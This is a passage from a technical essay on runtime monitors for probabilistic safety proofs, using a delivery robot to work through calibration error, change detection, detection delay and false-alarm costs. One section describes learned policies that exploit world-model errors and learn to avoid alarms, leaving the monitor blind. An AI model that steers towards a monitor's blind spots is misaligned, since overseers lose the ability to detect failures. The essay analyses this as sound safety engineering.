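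If the assumption holds on only 80% of the occasions when the monitor outputs 0.95, the error is at least 0.15.

This quantity is useful for the risk sum because it bounds the joint probability directly, without estimates of p or a miss rate. Suppose the monitor raises the alarm whenever its confidence falls below c. The probability that the assumption is false and the monitor is silent is then at most 1 − c + CCE at any moment. This bound applies to each moment separately, not to a mission as a whole.

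Ruchkin and colleagues prove two results that link the monitor's output to safety. If the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold, the chance of safety is at least the chance that they hold. The monitor therefore can't be more overconfident about safety than about the assumptions, and the same CCE applies to both. The second result covers the average error in either direction and adds two terms, one for safe behaviour that the model leaves out and one for safe behaviour that the assumptions exclude. A risk sum needs only the result about overconfidence.

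Most proofs have several assumptions, and the simplest way to combine their monitors is to multiply the outputs. If two perfectly calibrated monitors have outputs whose product is x, each output is at least x, so each assumption holds with probability at least x. If the assumptions are independent given x, both hold with probability at least x². The guaranteed upper bound on CCE is then the maximum of x − x², which is 0.25 at x = 0.5. At a combined confidence of 0.99 the gap is less than 0.01, so the guarantee is much tighter in the range where a monitor would raise no alarm. Without independence the guarantee can fail, as could happen in murky water.

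Tests of the approach used two simulated systems, a mountain car and an underwater vehicle. The car had to reach the top of its hill within 110 steps, and in about half of its 2,002 runs the hill was steeper than the proof assumed. The underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and in about a third of its 194 runs a stuck fin limited how fast it could turn. For each system, one monitor assessed whether the system was in a state that the proof covered, and another assessed whether its recent movements fitted the model.

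Ruchkin and colleagues summarise the average calibration error of the combined monitors as 0.1 to 0.2, although individual results range from 0.08 to 0.33. For the product of the two monitors, the average error in predicting safety was 0.13 for the car and 0.11 for the vehicle, and the CCE was 0.18 for both.

Recalibrating the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence worked for the vehicle, whose combined monitor became underconfident throughout. For the car, the CCE hardly changed, because one monitor became even more overconfident when its output was 0.9 or higher, which is the range a safety budget depends on.

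With an alarm threshold of 0.99 and a CCE of 0.18, the bound on the probability of an undetected violation is 0.19. The robot's budget allows about 0.0001, so the bound is about 1,900 times the allowed amount.

That comparison is a little unfair, because violations were so common in the tests. Suppose half the test runs violated an assumption, and 18% of the moments when the monitor was silent were violations. If only 1% of real missions involve a violation, and the monitor behaves as it did in the tests, Bayes' theorem reduces the 18% to about 0.2%. This is still about twenty times the 0.0001 needed. The 2,002 runs also couldn't establish a figure that low, since even a perfect record would support a bound of only about 0.0015. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning and not for the final decision about safety, which seems right.

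### Failures that leave the signals unchanged

Some failures are invisible to a given monitor. Suppose the floor is wet, but the robot's monitor uses only the measured distances to obstacles. Until the robot brakes hard, those distances look just as they would on a dry floor. The monitor has nothing else to go on, so it is exactly as likely to raise an alarm on the wet floor as on the dry one. Over the whole mission, that probability is the false-alarm probability δ. For a failure of this kind,

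$$P(D>d) \;\ge\; 1-\delta$$

With δ = 0.05, the monitor misses at least 95% of such failures. If false alarms are equally likely at any time and the alarm has to come during a particular 1,000 of the mission's 100,000 observations, it misses about 99.95%. It catches the rest only because a false alarm happens to come at the right time. More data or a better statistical test would not help.

If the failure changes the monitor's signals only slightly, it raises the chance of an alarm only slightly. Let Δ be the most that the failure changes the probability of any event the monitor could observe within the time allowed. Then the probability of an alarm is at most δ + Δ, and the probability of a miss is at least 1 − δ − Δ.

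Learned world models can also create blind spots. Wang and colleagues point out that a model that predicts rewards may not distinguish two histories that differ in something that determines which action is safe. For example, a delivery robot's network might learn to ignore the shine on a wet floor because it has no effect on delivery times. A monitor that reads the network's internal state would then miss the wet floor, even though the camera recorded it.

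Even a small share of invisible failures sets a lower bound on the miss term. If they make up one failure in fifty, the robot's miss term is at least 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.00019, nearly twice β, however good the monitor is otherwise. The only remedy is to change the signals, which the team could do by adding a moisture sensor or making the robot brake gently at the start of each corridor to test the grip.

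### Policies that seek out the model's errors

So far, the model's errors have been unrelated to how the robot chooses its actions. But many systems choose the actions that their world model predicts will turn out best. This favours actions whose results the model overestimates.

Suppose the robot can choose among 1,000 routes, and the model wrongly rates ten of them as fast and safe. The monitor would detect the problem on nine of the ten. If the robot chose at random, the probability of an undetected failure would be one in a thousand. If it always picks the route with the best prediction, it may well pick one of the ten every time, which would raise the probability to about one in ten. If the robot also learns from experience that alarms delay deliveries, it will avoid the nine routes where alarms occur and may settle on the tenth.

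In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its environment and plans with it. Researchers call the basic problem *model exploitation*. *RENEW* (2026) describes how a policy can find transitions that the model gets wrong and earn high predicted returns that do not carry over to the real environment. *World Models* (2026), a survey, still calls this a central concern. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) notes that controllers optimised in simulation routinely exploit differences between the simulator and real physics, and that an agent trained entirely inside a model lacks the trial and error that would correct the mistakes.

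The effect isn't inevitable. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task in which an agent swings up a two-part pendulum. This was probably because the agent planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. The comparison covered one task, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each. A robot that commits to a three-hour route has less chance to correct its plan.

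Several methods try to keep the policy away from places where the model is unreliable. According to *Beyond Conservatism* (2026), exploitation occurs when a policy visits regions with little data. MOReL discourages the policy from entering uncertain regions, and MOPO reduces the predicted reward there. This should lower p, but it may raise the miss rate. If the monitor relies on the same uncertainty estimate, the policy has already avoided every place where that estimate is high. The remaining model failures will mostly occur where the estimate is wrongly low, so the monitor will miss them. A monitor that used a different source of evidence would not have this weakness.

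These studies measure how policies exploit models, but not how often monitors miss the result. The closest evidence on misses comes from Terrosi and colleagues, whose monitor became less effective even though they had not trained the driver to avoid alarms. They ask whether including the alarms in training would make the effect worse, which seems likely. A miss rate measured on natural changes such as rain or dust will probably be too low for an optimised policy. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that teams must reassess the system and monitor together each time the learned part changes. For a robot that updates its policy every week, this would mean weekly tests with injected faults.

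### A figure for the robot

For a fixed policy, the values used above give a rough miss term of 0.0015, an overall miss rate of about 15%. The shared camera contributes 0.0005. A 1% chance of a faulty monitor program adds 0.0001, and so does a 1% miss rate on the kinds of failure that the team injected. If we cautiously assume that any failure may be new to the monitor and that it misses 1 in 12 new failures, these add about 0.0008. The monitor would remove 85% of the risk from model failure, but the misses alone would contribute fifteen times as much as β. More tests on familiar faults would reduce only one of the smallest parts of the total, while a separate camera for the monitor could remove up to a third of it.

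## Harm done before the alarm takes effect

Even a monitor that catches every failure can leave the system running for some time without a valid proof. The bound includes h(d + r) to cover this time, where h is the hazard rate and d + r is the number of observations until the fallback acts, which is zero for some systems.

### When one reading is enough

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014) derives monitors from proofs about models without probabilities. Such a model allows some next states and forbids all others, so a single forbidden reading shows that the model has failed.

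Their running example is a water tank whose controller may choose any inflow that cannot overfill the tank before its next turn. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and contains 90, and the controller gets a turn at least every 5 seconds. It may then let in at most 2 litres a second. If it chooses 1 litre a second, the model predicts 95 litres after 5 seconds, and a reading of 97 contradicts the model. The tank has not overflowed yet, so the fallback, which drains it, starts from a safe state.

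This check would catch a larger error too late. If the valve actually let in 3 litres a second, the tank would overflow before the next reading. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which rejects any command that could cause harm before the next reading if the real flow differed from the model by up to a stated maximum. If that maximum is 0.5 litres a second, the controller may choose a flow of at most 1.5 litres a second when the level is 90. A third monitor checks that the controller's commands are among those the proof covers.

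Under these conditions, the alarm comes at the first observation that contradicts the model, so d = 0. If the fallback also acts at once, h(d + r) is zero for any h. This requires every failure to show in a single pair of readings, and the readings to come often enough. The real system must also stay within the stated distance of the model, and the fallback must be safe from every state in which it might take over, even with that deviation. Without a limit on the deviation, Mitsch and Platzer promise only a best effort from the fallback. The result of zero therefore depends on a second, weaker model of what the system can do once the first has failed. Mitsch and Platzer include cars, trains and a ground robot in their case studies, but report a prediction monitor only for the water tank.

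Mitsch and Platzer include the expected sensor error in the model to give the monitor some tolerance. But if readings are accurate only to within 2 litres, a reading of 97 litres no longer contradicts a prediction of 95. Unless the monitor combines many readings, it could then miss a valve that lets in slightly too much water.

### Adding up weak evidence

Almost any reading is possible under a probabilistic model, so if the robot's dropout rate rises from one reading in a thousand to one in a hundred, each dropout is only weak evidence of the change. Statisticians measure this evidence by the logarithm of the ratio between the reading's probabilities under the new and old rates, in units called nats. Each dropout adds 2.3 nats of evidence for the higher rate, and each normal reading subtracts about 0.009.

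The standard way to add up this evidence is Page's CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure. The monitor keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Without the reset, 50,000 observations of normal operation would take the total to about −340. After a failure, it would then take some 24,000 observations just to get back to zero.

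With a threshold of 14.5, seven dropouts within about 180 readings raise the alarm, and so do ten within about 940. This threshold keeps false alarms at least two million observations apart on average, or about one in every 20 missions.

How quickly could any monitor detect the change at that false-alarm rate? Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, gave the classic treatment of this problem. Much of Lorden's early work on the subject came out of collaborations with researchers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*. Lorden looked at the average delay in the worst case, meaning that the failure comes at the worst moment and after the least helpful observations. For CUSUM, this is when the total stands at zero. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the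 result as

$$\text{average delay} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\ln A}{I}$$

where A is the average number of observations between false alarms and I is the average evidence per observation after the failure. I is also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The formula is an approximation for large A, and CUSUM achieves it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains it simply: the monitor has to collect ln A nats before it stops, and each observation supplies I of them.

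For the tenfold rise in dropouts, I is about 0.014, so the average delay is about 1,030 observations, or a little under two minutes. If the rate only doubles, I falls to 0.00039 and the delay grows to about 37,500 observations, or more than an hour. The false alarm rate has much less effect on the delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises the threshold by 2.3 nats, which adds about 160 observations to the delay for the tenfold rise.

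The evidence per observation varies widely between applications. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates about 3.5 nats per token (a word or part of a word) for a signal that shows when a language model has started to make things up. At that rate, 14.5 nats would take about four tokens. The tutorial by Xie and colleagues has a much harder example, where the average of some noisy data shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. The shift is too small to see in a plot, and each observation supplies only 0.005 nats. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it after 60 observations, which was lucky, since 60 observations supply 0.3 nats on average. Lowering the threshold to 1 caused a false alarm at observation 112 in the same data.

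Using this result in the risk sum is a problem because CUSUM requires knowing how the data are distributed after the failure, and because the formula limits only the average time between false alarms. As *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out, an average allows false alarms to cluster early. A monitor that raised a false alarm at the start of half its missions, and after four million observations in the rest, would still average two million, but its δ would be at least 0.5.

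### Betting against the model

Another family of monitors controls δ directly. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each observation before seeing it. The odds are set so that no bet makes money on average while the model holds. The monitor can't borrow, so its wealth never falls below zero. If its wealth still grows large, the model is probably wrong.

*Ville's inequality* makes this precise. While the model holds,

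$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\delta) \;\le\; \delta$$

To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches 1/δ, and let q be the probability that this ever happens. Its average wealth on stopping is at least q/δ. No bet makes money on average, so this average can't be more than the one unit the monitor started with, and q is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the monitor raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 20 times the starting amount.

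*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) traces the result to Ville's work on binary sequences. The result is useful here because it bounds the probability that a false alarm ever occurs. By contrast, a team that ran an ordinary test with a 5% error rate on each of 100 independent blocks of data would have a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm. A betting monitor can check its wealth after every observation for as long as the mission lasts, and can set each stake using all the data collected so far.

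CUSUM's evidence is the logarithm of the monitor's wealth in one such game. For the robot's dropouts, the bet multiplies that wealth by 10 after a dropout and by 0.991 after a normal reading. If one reading in a thousand is a dropout, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If one in a hundred is, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.014 nats per reading.

If the dropout rate only doubles, the same bets lose about 0.0044 nats per observation, so the monitor may well never raise an alarm even though the model has failed. Ville's inequality doesn't rule this out, because it bounds only the probability of a false alarm. To bound the delay, we need an assumption about the size of the failure.

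*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) has the same asymmetry. Its monitors start a new bet at every observation and add up the winnings, so there is always new money to bet when the failure comes. The guarantee on false alarms needs no assumption about the failure, and holds even if an adversary watches the data and picks the worst moment for the failure. The bounds on delay apply only to special cases. One example tests for an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results, assuming little more than that no game ends with a margin above 80 points. The monitor raises the alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

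Shin and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of the average time between false alarms, but it also gives a value for δ. While the model holds, the average total winnings at any stopping time are at most the average stopping time. If the monitor stops at the alarm or at the end of the robot's mission, whichever comes first, the average winnings are at most 100,000. With the threshold at two million, the chance of a false alarm during the mission is therefore at most 0.05.

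Strictly controlling δ slows detection. In the experiments in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025), methods that limited the probability of any false alarm had much longer average delays than methods that limited only the average rate of false alarms.

### A monitor for supermartingale certificates

Giacobbe and colleagues apply betting to the certificates described earlier, whose average value must not rise, or must fall at some minimum rate. After each observation, their monitor takes the change in the certificate's value, subtracts the change that the certificate allows, and scales the result to give a score that is never below −1. While the certificate's condition holds, the average score is at most zero.

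In the example of a robot on a hill, a step forward scores −1/4 and a slip scores 3/4. On flat ground the robot slips a quarter of the time, so the average score is zero. If the monitor stakes a fifth of its wealth on each step, a slip multiplies that wealth by 1.15 and a step forward multiplies it by 0.95, which averages to 1 on flat ground. At the steepest point of the steepest hill, the robot slips half the time, and the monitor's wealth grows by an average of 5% per step.

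The alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1/δ, so Ville's inequality gives the guarantee on false alarms that we have already used. For the delay, Giacobbe and colleagues prove that the monitor raises an alarm within N observations of the failure with probability at least 1 − γ if

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\rho\gamma}$$

Here ε is a lower limit on the average score after the failure, so it measures how badly the real system violates the certificate. The starting capital ρ is the money in the relevant betting account when the failure begins, and γ is the probability that the alarm takes longer than N observations. (Peper and colleagues use γ differently, for the fit of a model.) The result also requires the violation to persist, the scores to be at most 1, and the betting fraction to stay constant at ε/2.

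The proof is short. After N observations, the average scores add up to at least Nε. Bad luck can make the actual sum smaller, but with probability at least 1 − γ by no more than √(2N ln(1/γ)). With a stake of ε/2, the logarithm of the account's wealth then grows by at least

$$\frac{N\varepsilon^2}{8} - \ln\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

The alarm is raised when the account grows from ρ to 1/δ, which requires ln(1/(δρ)) nats of growth. Setting the account's growth equal to this amount and solving for N gives the bound. As in Lorden's result, making false alarms rarer increases the required time only logarithmically, while halving the size of the violation quadruples it.

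In their tests on the heated building mentioned earlier, the best monitor took longer to detect a smaller loss of heating. Its median delay was 732 observations when the heater lost 12% of its effectiveness and 3,043 when it lost 8%. This monitor based its bets on what had happened before in similar states, which helped because the certificate failed in only some states. Two monitors that ignored the state didn't detect the failure in any of the 50 runs at either setting.

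The tests also included a standard feedback controller, weakened by reducing its control input. With a 20% reduction, all three monitors raised an alarm in every run, with median delays between 1,349 and 2,264 observations. With a 5% reduction, they raised an alarm in only 19, 12 and 16 of the 50 runs, although the certificate's condition failed at every observation and the runs could last for 32,768 observations. The average score was only about 0.01, too small for the monitors to detect reliably above the noise.

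### The figure for the robot

We can now put numbers into the bracket P(D > d) + h(d + r). Suppose the robot has a certificate monitor of this kind, with δ = 0.05, ρ = 0.5 and failures large enough that ε = 0.1. The reaction time r is zero and h is 0.00001, as before. Solving the detection bound for γ gives an upper limit on the miss probability at any cut d:

$$P(D>d) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\delta\rho}\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 d/8} \;=\; 40\,e^{-d/800}$$

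The bracket is therefore at most

$$40\,e^{-d/800} + 0.00001\,d$$

The best cut is where the derivative is zero:

$$\frac{40}{800}\,e^{-d/800} = 0.00001 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e^{-d/800} = 0.0002 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = 800\,\ln 5000 \approx 6{,}800$$

At this cut, the miss probability is at most 40 × 0.0002 = 0.008 and the harm before the alarm is at most 0.068, so the bracket comes to about 0.076. Multiplied by p = 0.01, it contributes about 0.00076 to the total, compared with 0.01 for a robot without a monitor. About a tenth of the 0.00076 comes from misses. That tenth replaces the 0.0001 we allowed earlier for misses of familiar faults, so a team should not count both.

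For any values of the symbols, the smallest bracket is

$$\frac{8h}{\varepsilon^2}\left[\,1 + \ln\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8h\,\delta\rho}\,\right]$$

Reducing δ tenfold, to 0.005, moves the best cut to about 8,700 observations and raises the bracket to 0.095 and the contribution to 0.00095. A tenfold reduction in false alarms therefore increases harm of this type by about a quarter. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the consequences of false alarms are.

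Setting ρ = 0.5 is too generous for most failures. In these tests, Giacobbe and colleagues open a new account every 256 observations, because accounts that have been betting for a long time may have lost nearly all their capital. The first account gets half of the total capital, so 0.5 is right only for a failure at the very start. Detecting a failure halfway through the robot's mission would depend on an account that gets about 1/39,000 of the total. The best cut is then about 14,700 observations, and the contribution is about 0.0016.

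No schedule can avoid this entirely, because the accounts have to share one unit of capital. A team that knows the length of the mission can at least divide the capital equally. The robot would need 391 accounts, and the contribution would be about 0.0012 no matter when the failure occurred.

On the other hand, the detection bound is loose. Suppose every score is +1 or −1, and +1 comes up 55% of the time, so that ε = 0.1. With a stake of 0.05, an account that starts with half the capital reaches the threshold after about 1,000 observations on average. If we trust h throughout, we can multiply it by this average delay instead of using a cut, which reduces the contribution for a failure at the start from 0.00076 to about 0.0001.

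A better monitor could also help only up to a limit. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) proves a version of Lorden's bound for monitors that use only the range of the data and a limit on their average. For these scores, the information is about 0.005 nats per observation. With false alarms two million observations apart, the worst-case average delay is at least about 2,900 observations, which contributes roughly 0.0003. For a failure that may come at any time, the achievable contribution is probably between 0.0003 and 0.0012.

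All of this assumes ε = 0.1, which is a large violation. The 20% loss of control in the tests had an average score of 0.038. With ε = 0.038 and ρ back at 0.5, the contribution is 0.0041. With ε = 0.01, the bracketed term exceeds 1 and the monitor does not help.

Smaller violations are presumably less dangerous, but that may not make up for the longer time they take to detect. Suppose a failure is ten times weaker than in the running example, with ε = 0.01, and also ten times less dangerous, with h = 0.000001. The monitor will often not detect it within the mission. Over 100,000 observations the hazard adds up to 0.1, so the failure can contribute as much as 0.001 to the total probability of harm, which is more than the stronger failure's 0.00076. A team that tests its monitor only on severe faults would miss this larger contribution.

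### Where the hazard rate could come from

So far, we have taken h as given. It is probably the weakest part of the bound, because theorems support every other number in the bracket, but the proof does not cover a system whose model has failed.

A team can estimate h by breaking the model on purpose and letting the system run. This directly measures the probability of harm within d observations of the failure, which is all the bound requires, so there is no need to estimate a rate for each observation. By the 3/n rule, 44 failures that each run for 6,800 observations without harm support an upper limit of 3/44, or 0.068, which is the value we used. At ten observations a second, the 44 runs together take a little over eight hours, preferably in a simulator or with padded shelves. As with the miss rate, the result applies only to the failures that the engineers thought of injecting.

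The alternative is a second model that assumes less than the first, so it can still hold after the first has failed. Physical limits are the best candidates. Suppose a mechanical governor keeps the robot below 1 metre per second whatever its software does. If the nearest shelf is 4 metres away when the model fails, the robot can't reach it for 4 seconds, so h is zero for the first 40 observations. The governor also limits the robot's energy. A 50-kilogram robot at 1 metre per second carries 25 joules. If the safety specification counts only impacts above that energy as harm, h is zero for as long as the governor works.

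A weaker model can also be probabilistic. In the toy certificate from earlier, the robot has m notches of clearance from a shelf and loses one with probability 1/11 at each observation. Suppose this probability rises after the failure, but to no more than 1/5. The old certificate, 10⁻ᵐ, no longer works, but 4⁻ᵐ does, because

$$\tfrac{4}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}\,4^{-m} + \tfrac{1}{5}\cdot 4\cdot 4^{-m} \;=\; 4^{-m}$$

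If the failure occurs when the robot has four notches of clearance, the probability that it ever hits the shelf is at most 1/256, or about 0.004. This bound is far below 0.076 and doesn't depend on an alarm.

The second model can also fail, so the team has to add the probability that it fails given that the first already has. That probability may be much higher than the second model's ordinary failure rate. For example, a flood in the corridor could make the original model fail and also raise the chance of losing a notch to more than 1/5. A governor on the wheels is less likely to fail from such a shared cause, though it would not stop the robot from sliding.

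ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses a related idea. It defines the *fault-tolerant time interval* as the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Detection and reaction together must fit within this interval. In our terms, the team sets d + r equal to the interval, takes h as zero within it, and treats every later alarm as a miss. The team then doesn't have to estimate how dangerous the broken system is after the interval, because the bound already assumes the worst case. Aviation sets a comparable limit, called the time to alert.

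The interval still has to come from a model of the vehicle, and a fault that nobody analysed may cause harm sooner. The interval is also too short for most statistical monitors. If a steering fault left half a second, the system would have five observations at the robot's rate, while our best cut of 6,800 observations takes more than 11 minutes. Faster sampling would shorten this if the extra readings were independent, but readings a few milliseconds apart usually carry much the same information. For hazards this fast, the monitor works only if the failure shows in one or two readings, as in the water tank.

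A constant rate is most misleading when a single early action can't be undone. Suppose the robot's route includes a ramp down to a loading dock, and 5% of model failures begin just as it drives onto the ramp, where a wrong estimate of its grip sends it over the edge. These failures alone add 0.05 to the bracket, or 0.0005 to the total. Cutting the detection delay from 6,800 observations to 680 would change neither figure, because the harm occurs within the first few observations.

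The team would have to handle the ramp separately. Waiting at the top for the statistical monitor to gather enough evidence could take 11 minutes per delivery, and would not help if the ramp were slippery and the corridor dry. A barrier along the edge would make the mistake harmless. If the dock has no room for one, the robot could go to the top of the ramp, do the braking test suggested earlier, which takes a second or two, and turn back if its grip falls outside the model.

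## What false alarms cost, and how that moves the alarm threshold

A monitor that always raised the alarm before the robot left its charging station would never miss a problem or detect one late, but the robot would never deliver anything. How sensitive the monitor should be therefore depends on how bad false alarms are.

### Lost deliveries, slow responses and disabled monitors

With δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, about five in six of the robot's alarms could be false. Each false alarm means a lost delivery, and someone may have to fetch the robot. A false alarm may also affect how people respond to the next one.

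Hospitals have good data on false alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive care patients over 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. Trained nurses checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

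*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* used video to measure how quickly 36 nurses at a children's hospital responded to potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. It grouped these alarms by how many alarms needing no action the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, ordinary ward |
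|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These times come from a statistical model fitted to the recordings. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were, so a busy shift might explain both the alarms and the delays. Alarm fatigue is a likely explanation, but the study does not prove it.

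In the bound, a slow human response increases r, the time the fallback needs to take effect. Suppose a remote operator has to confirm each of the robot's alarms and responds as the intensive care nurses did. The response time then rises from 2.8 minutes to 8.5 minutes, which is from 1,680 observations to 5,100 at ten observations a second. The delay's contribution to the total, p × h × r, rises from 0.00017 to 0.00051. This increase is more than three times the residual risk β.

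Some people respond to false alarms by turning the alarm off. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped. Someone had silenced the alarm, so nobody noticed in time. In aviation, fake satellite signals can confuse the system that warns pilots of high ground. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* describes false warnings as routine, sometimes hours after the interference, and says many crews inhibit the system as a result. A working group on the problem called the number of false alerts "astounding" in a summary hosted by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency.

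A monitor misses every failure while it is off. If the robot's operators disabled theirs on one mission in twenty, the contribution from misses and late alarms would rise from 0.00076 to about 0.0012, an increase that a test of the monitor itself would not reveal.

### A price for each kind of error

Littlewood and Rushby add false alarms to their analysis by giving each type of error a cost. The costs include money and reputation as well as safety, all converted to one scale. Their bound for a monitored system is

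$$\text{risk per unit time} \;\le\; c_1\,(M_1 + F_A P_{B1}) \;+\; c_2\,(M_2 + F_{B2} P_{B2})$$

The first bracket is the rate of undetected failures from their earlier formula, and c₁ is the cost of each failure. The second bracket is the rate of false alarms, and c₂ is the cost of each alarm. M₂ covers false alarms caused by parts that the system and its monitor share, such as a sensor. P_B2 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that can make it raise false alarms, and F_B2 is how often it raises them if it has that fault.

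Littlewood and Rushby consider a P_B1 of one in a thousand low enough for misses, but they suggest that P_B2 may have to be as low as one in a million for false alarms. The monitor can miss a failure only when the main system fails. If that happens once in 10,000 hours, a P_B1 of one in a thousand keeps undetected failures to one in ten million hours. A faulty monitor, however, can raise a false alarm at any time. If it would do so every ten hours, keeping false alarms equally rare requires a P_B2 of one in a million.

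They see two ways to relax this requirement. If the monitor raises no false alarms in extensive testing, F_B2 could come down to about one in a thousand, and a P_B2 of one in a thousand might then be enough. The other is to make false alarms cause little disruption.

For a statistical monitor, which raises false alarms by design, P_B2 is 1 and the designers choose the false-alarm rate. They then use the formula to choose a threshold, weighing the losses from misses and late alarms against the losses from false alarms.

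### Two warnings in the air

The Airbus A340 with the faulty definition of a healthy fuel computer had a backup warning that could have alerted the crew. According to *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), one engine ran down about 11 hours after take-off from Hong Kong. A few minutes later a second began to lose power, and it recovered only after the pilots opened valves that let the engines share fuel. The tanks feeding these two engines showed empty because the automatic transfer from the other tanks had stopped. The pilots diverted to Amsterdam and landed safely on three engines.

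The fuel computer in charge would normally have warned them once one of these tanks had held less than 1,000 kilograms for more than a minute. According to the AAIB, either of two processors in that computer could trigger the warning. The backup device also detected low fuel, between 704 and 840 kilograms in these two tanks, but the warning system ignored it as long as one fuel computer seemed to be working.

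Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms, since a working fuel computer has more sensor data and can judge the fuel level more accurately. If so, it was a poor trade, because pilots would have responded to a false alarm with their standard checks, whereas a miss could have led to the loss of the aircraft. The CAA's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* includes a recommendation that American rules require low-fuel warnings independent of the system that controls the fuel.

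On American Airlines Flight 903, the dangerous error was a false alarm. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the American accident investigators, describes how the Airbus A300 stalled at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach in May 1997, rolled steeply left and right, and fell more than 3,000 feet. While the pilots were trying to recover, the false alarm blanked their main displays for two to three seconds, leaving only the standby instruments. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

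The computers driving the displays had reset themselves. They treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of unreliable data and ran a self-test, to avoid showing the pilots false readings. This time the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The NTSB asked for a software change to prevent such resets during an upset. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that a much better check was possible within that part of the aircraft, and conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution there.

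Airbus told the investigators that nobody had reported such a reset during an upset before. A very low false-alarm rate therefore gave little protection, because the false alarm was most likely when it could do the most harm. This may be common, since unusual readings trigger monitors and dangerous situations produce unusual readings. The probability of harm under the fallback after a false alarm is f_false. A team that measures it by triggering alarms at random during quiet missions may greatly underestimate it.

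### The best threshold for the robot

Let C_H be the cost of harm and C_F the cost of a false alarm. We assume for now that the fallback is harmless. Using the smallest bracket from the delay analysis, the part of the average cost per mission that depends on δ is at most

$$J(\delta) \;=\; \delta\,C_F \;+\; p\,C_H\,\frac{8h}{\varepsilon^2}\left[1+\ln\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8h\,\delta\rho}\right]$$

Raising δ increases the first part in proportion but reduces the second only logarithmically. The minimum is where the derivative is zero:

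$$C_F - \frac{8hp}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{C_H}{\delta} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta^* = \frac{8hp}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{C_H}{C_F}$$

For the robot, with ε = 0.1, the best δ is 0.00008 × C_H/C_F. If harm costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, this gives δ = 0.08, and the monitor should raise the alarm when its wealth reaches 12.5 times the starting amount. If harm costs 100 times as much, δ is 0.008 and the threshold is 125 times the starting amount.

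At the optimum, the expected cost of false alarms per mission is 0.00008 × C_H, whatever a single one costs. If each false alarm costs a tenth as much, the robot should have ten times as many. The starting capital ρ doesn't affect this result, so how much capital the monitor has left when the failure comes doesn't matter here.

Few teams know C_H/C_F precisely, but a rough estimate is enough to choose δ. At a ratio of 1,000, a δ half or twice the best value raises J by only 2–3%. A δ ten times too small raises J by about 14%, while one ten times too large raises it by about two thirds, so a team that is unsure should choose the smaller δ.

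The result depends on several conditions:

- The alarm ends the mission, and a false alarm costs the same whenever it occurs.
- Failures have a known strength ε and a constant hazard rate h. For the 20% loss of control in the tests by Giacobbe and colleagues, where ε was 0.038, the best δ at a ratio of 1,000 would be 0.55.
- The probability p is right. If the team can defend only p = 0.05, the best δ is five times as large.
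- The formula minimises an upper bound on the cost, and the detection bound in it is loose. In the earlier example where every score was +1 or −1, the average delay itself would give a best δ of about 0.027 instead of 0.08.

Even with the best threshold, the robot may not be worth running. At a ratio of 1,000, false alarms cost 0.08 C_F per mission, harm after a model failure costs at most 0.72 C_F, and the two proof terms together add at most 0.2 C_F, for a total of about 1.0 C_F. If a delivery is worth as much as a false alarm costs, then on these pessimistic figures running the robot has no net benefit. At a ratio of 100, the total is about 0.12 C_F, and the deliveries are clearly worthwhile.

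### When the fallback can cause harm

If the fallback causes harm with probability f_false after a false alarm, each false alarm costs C_F + f_false × C_H on average. The best δ becomes

$$\delta^* = \frac{8hp}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{C_H}{C_F + f_{\text{false}}\,C_H}$$

The term for harm after a true alarm, p × f_true, hardly depends on the threshold, so it drops out.

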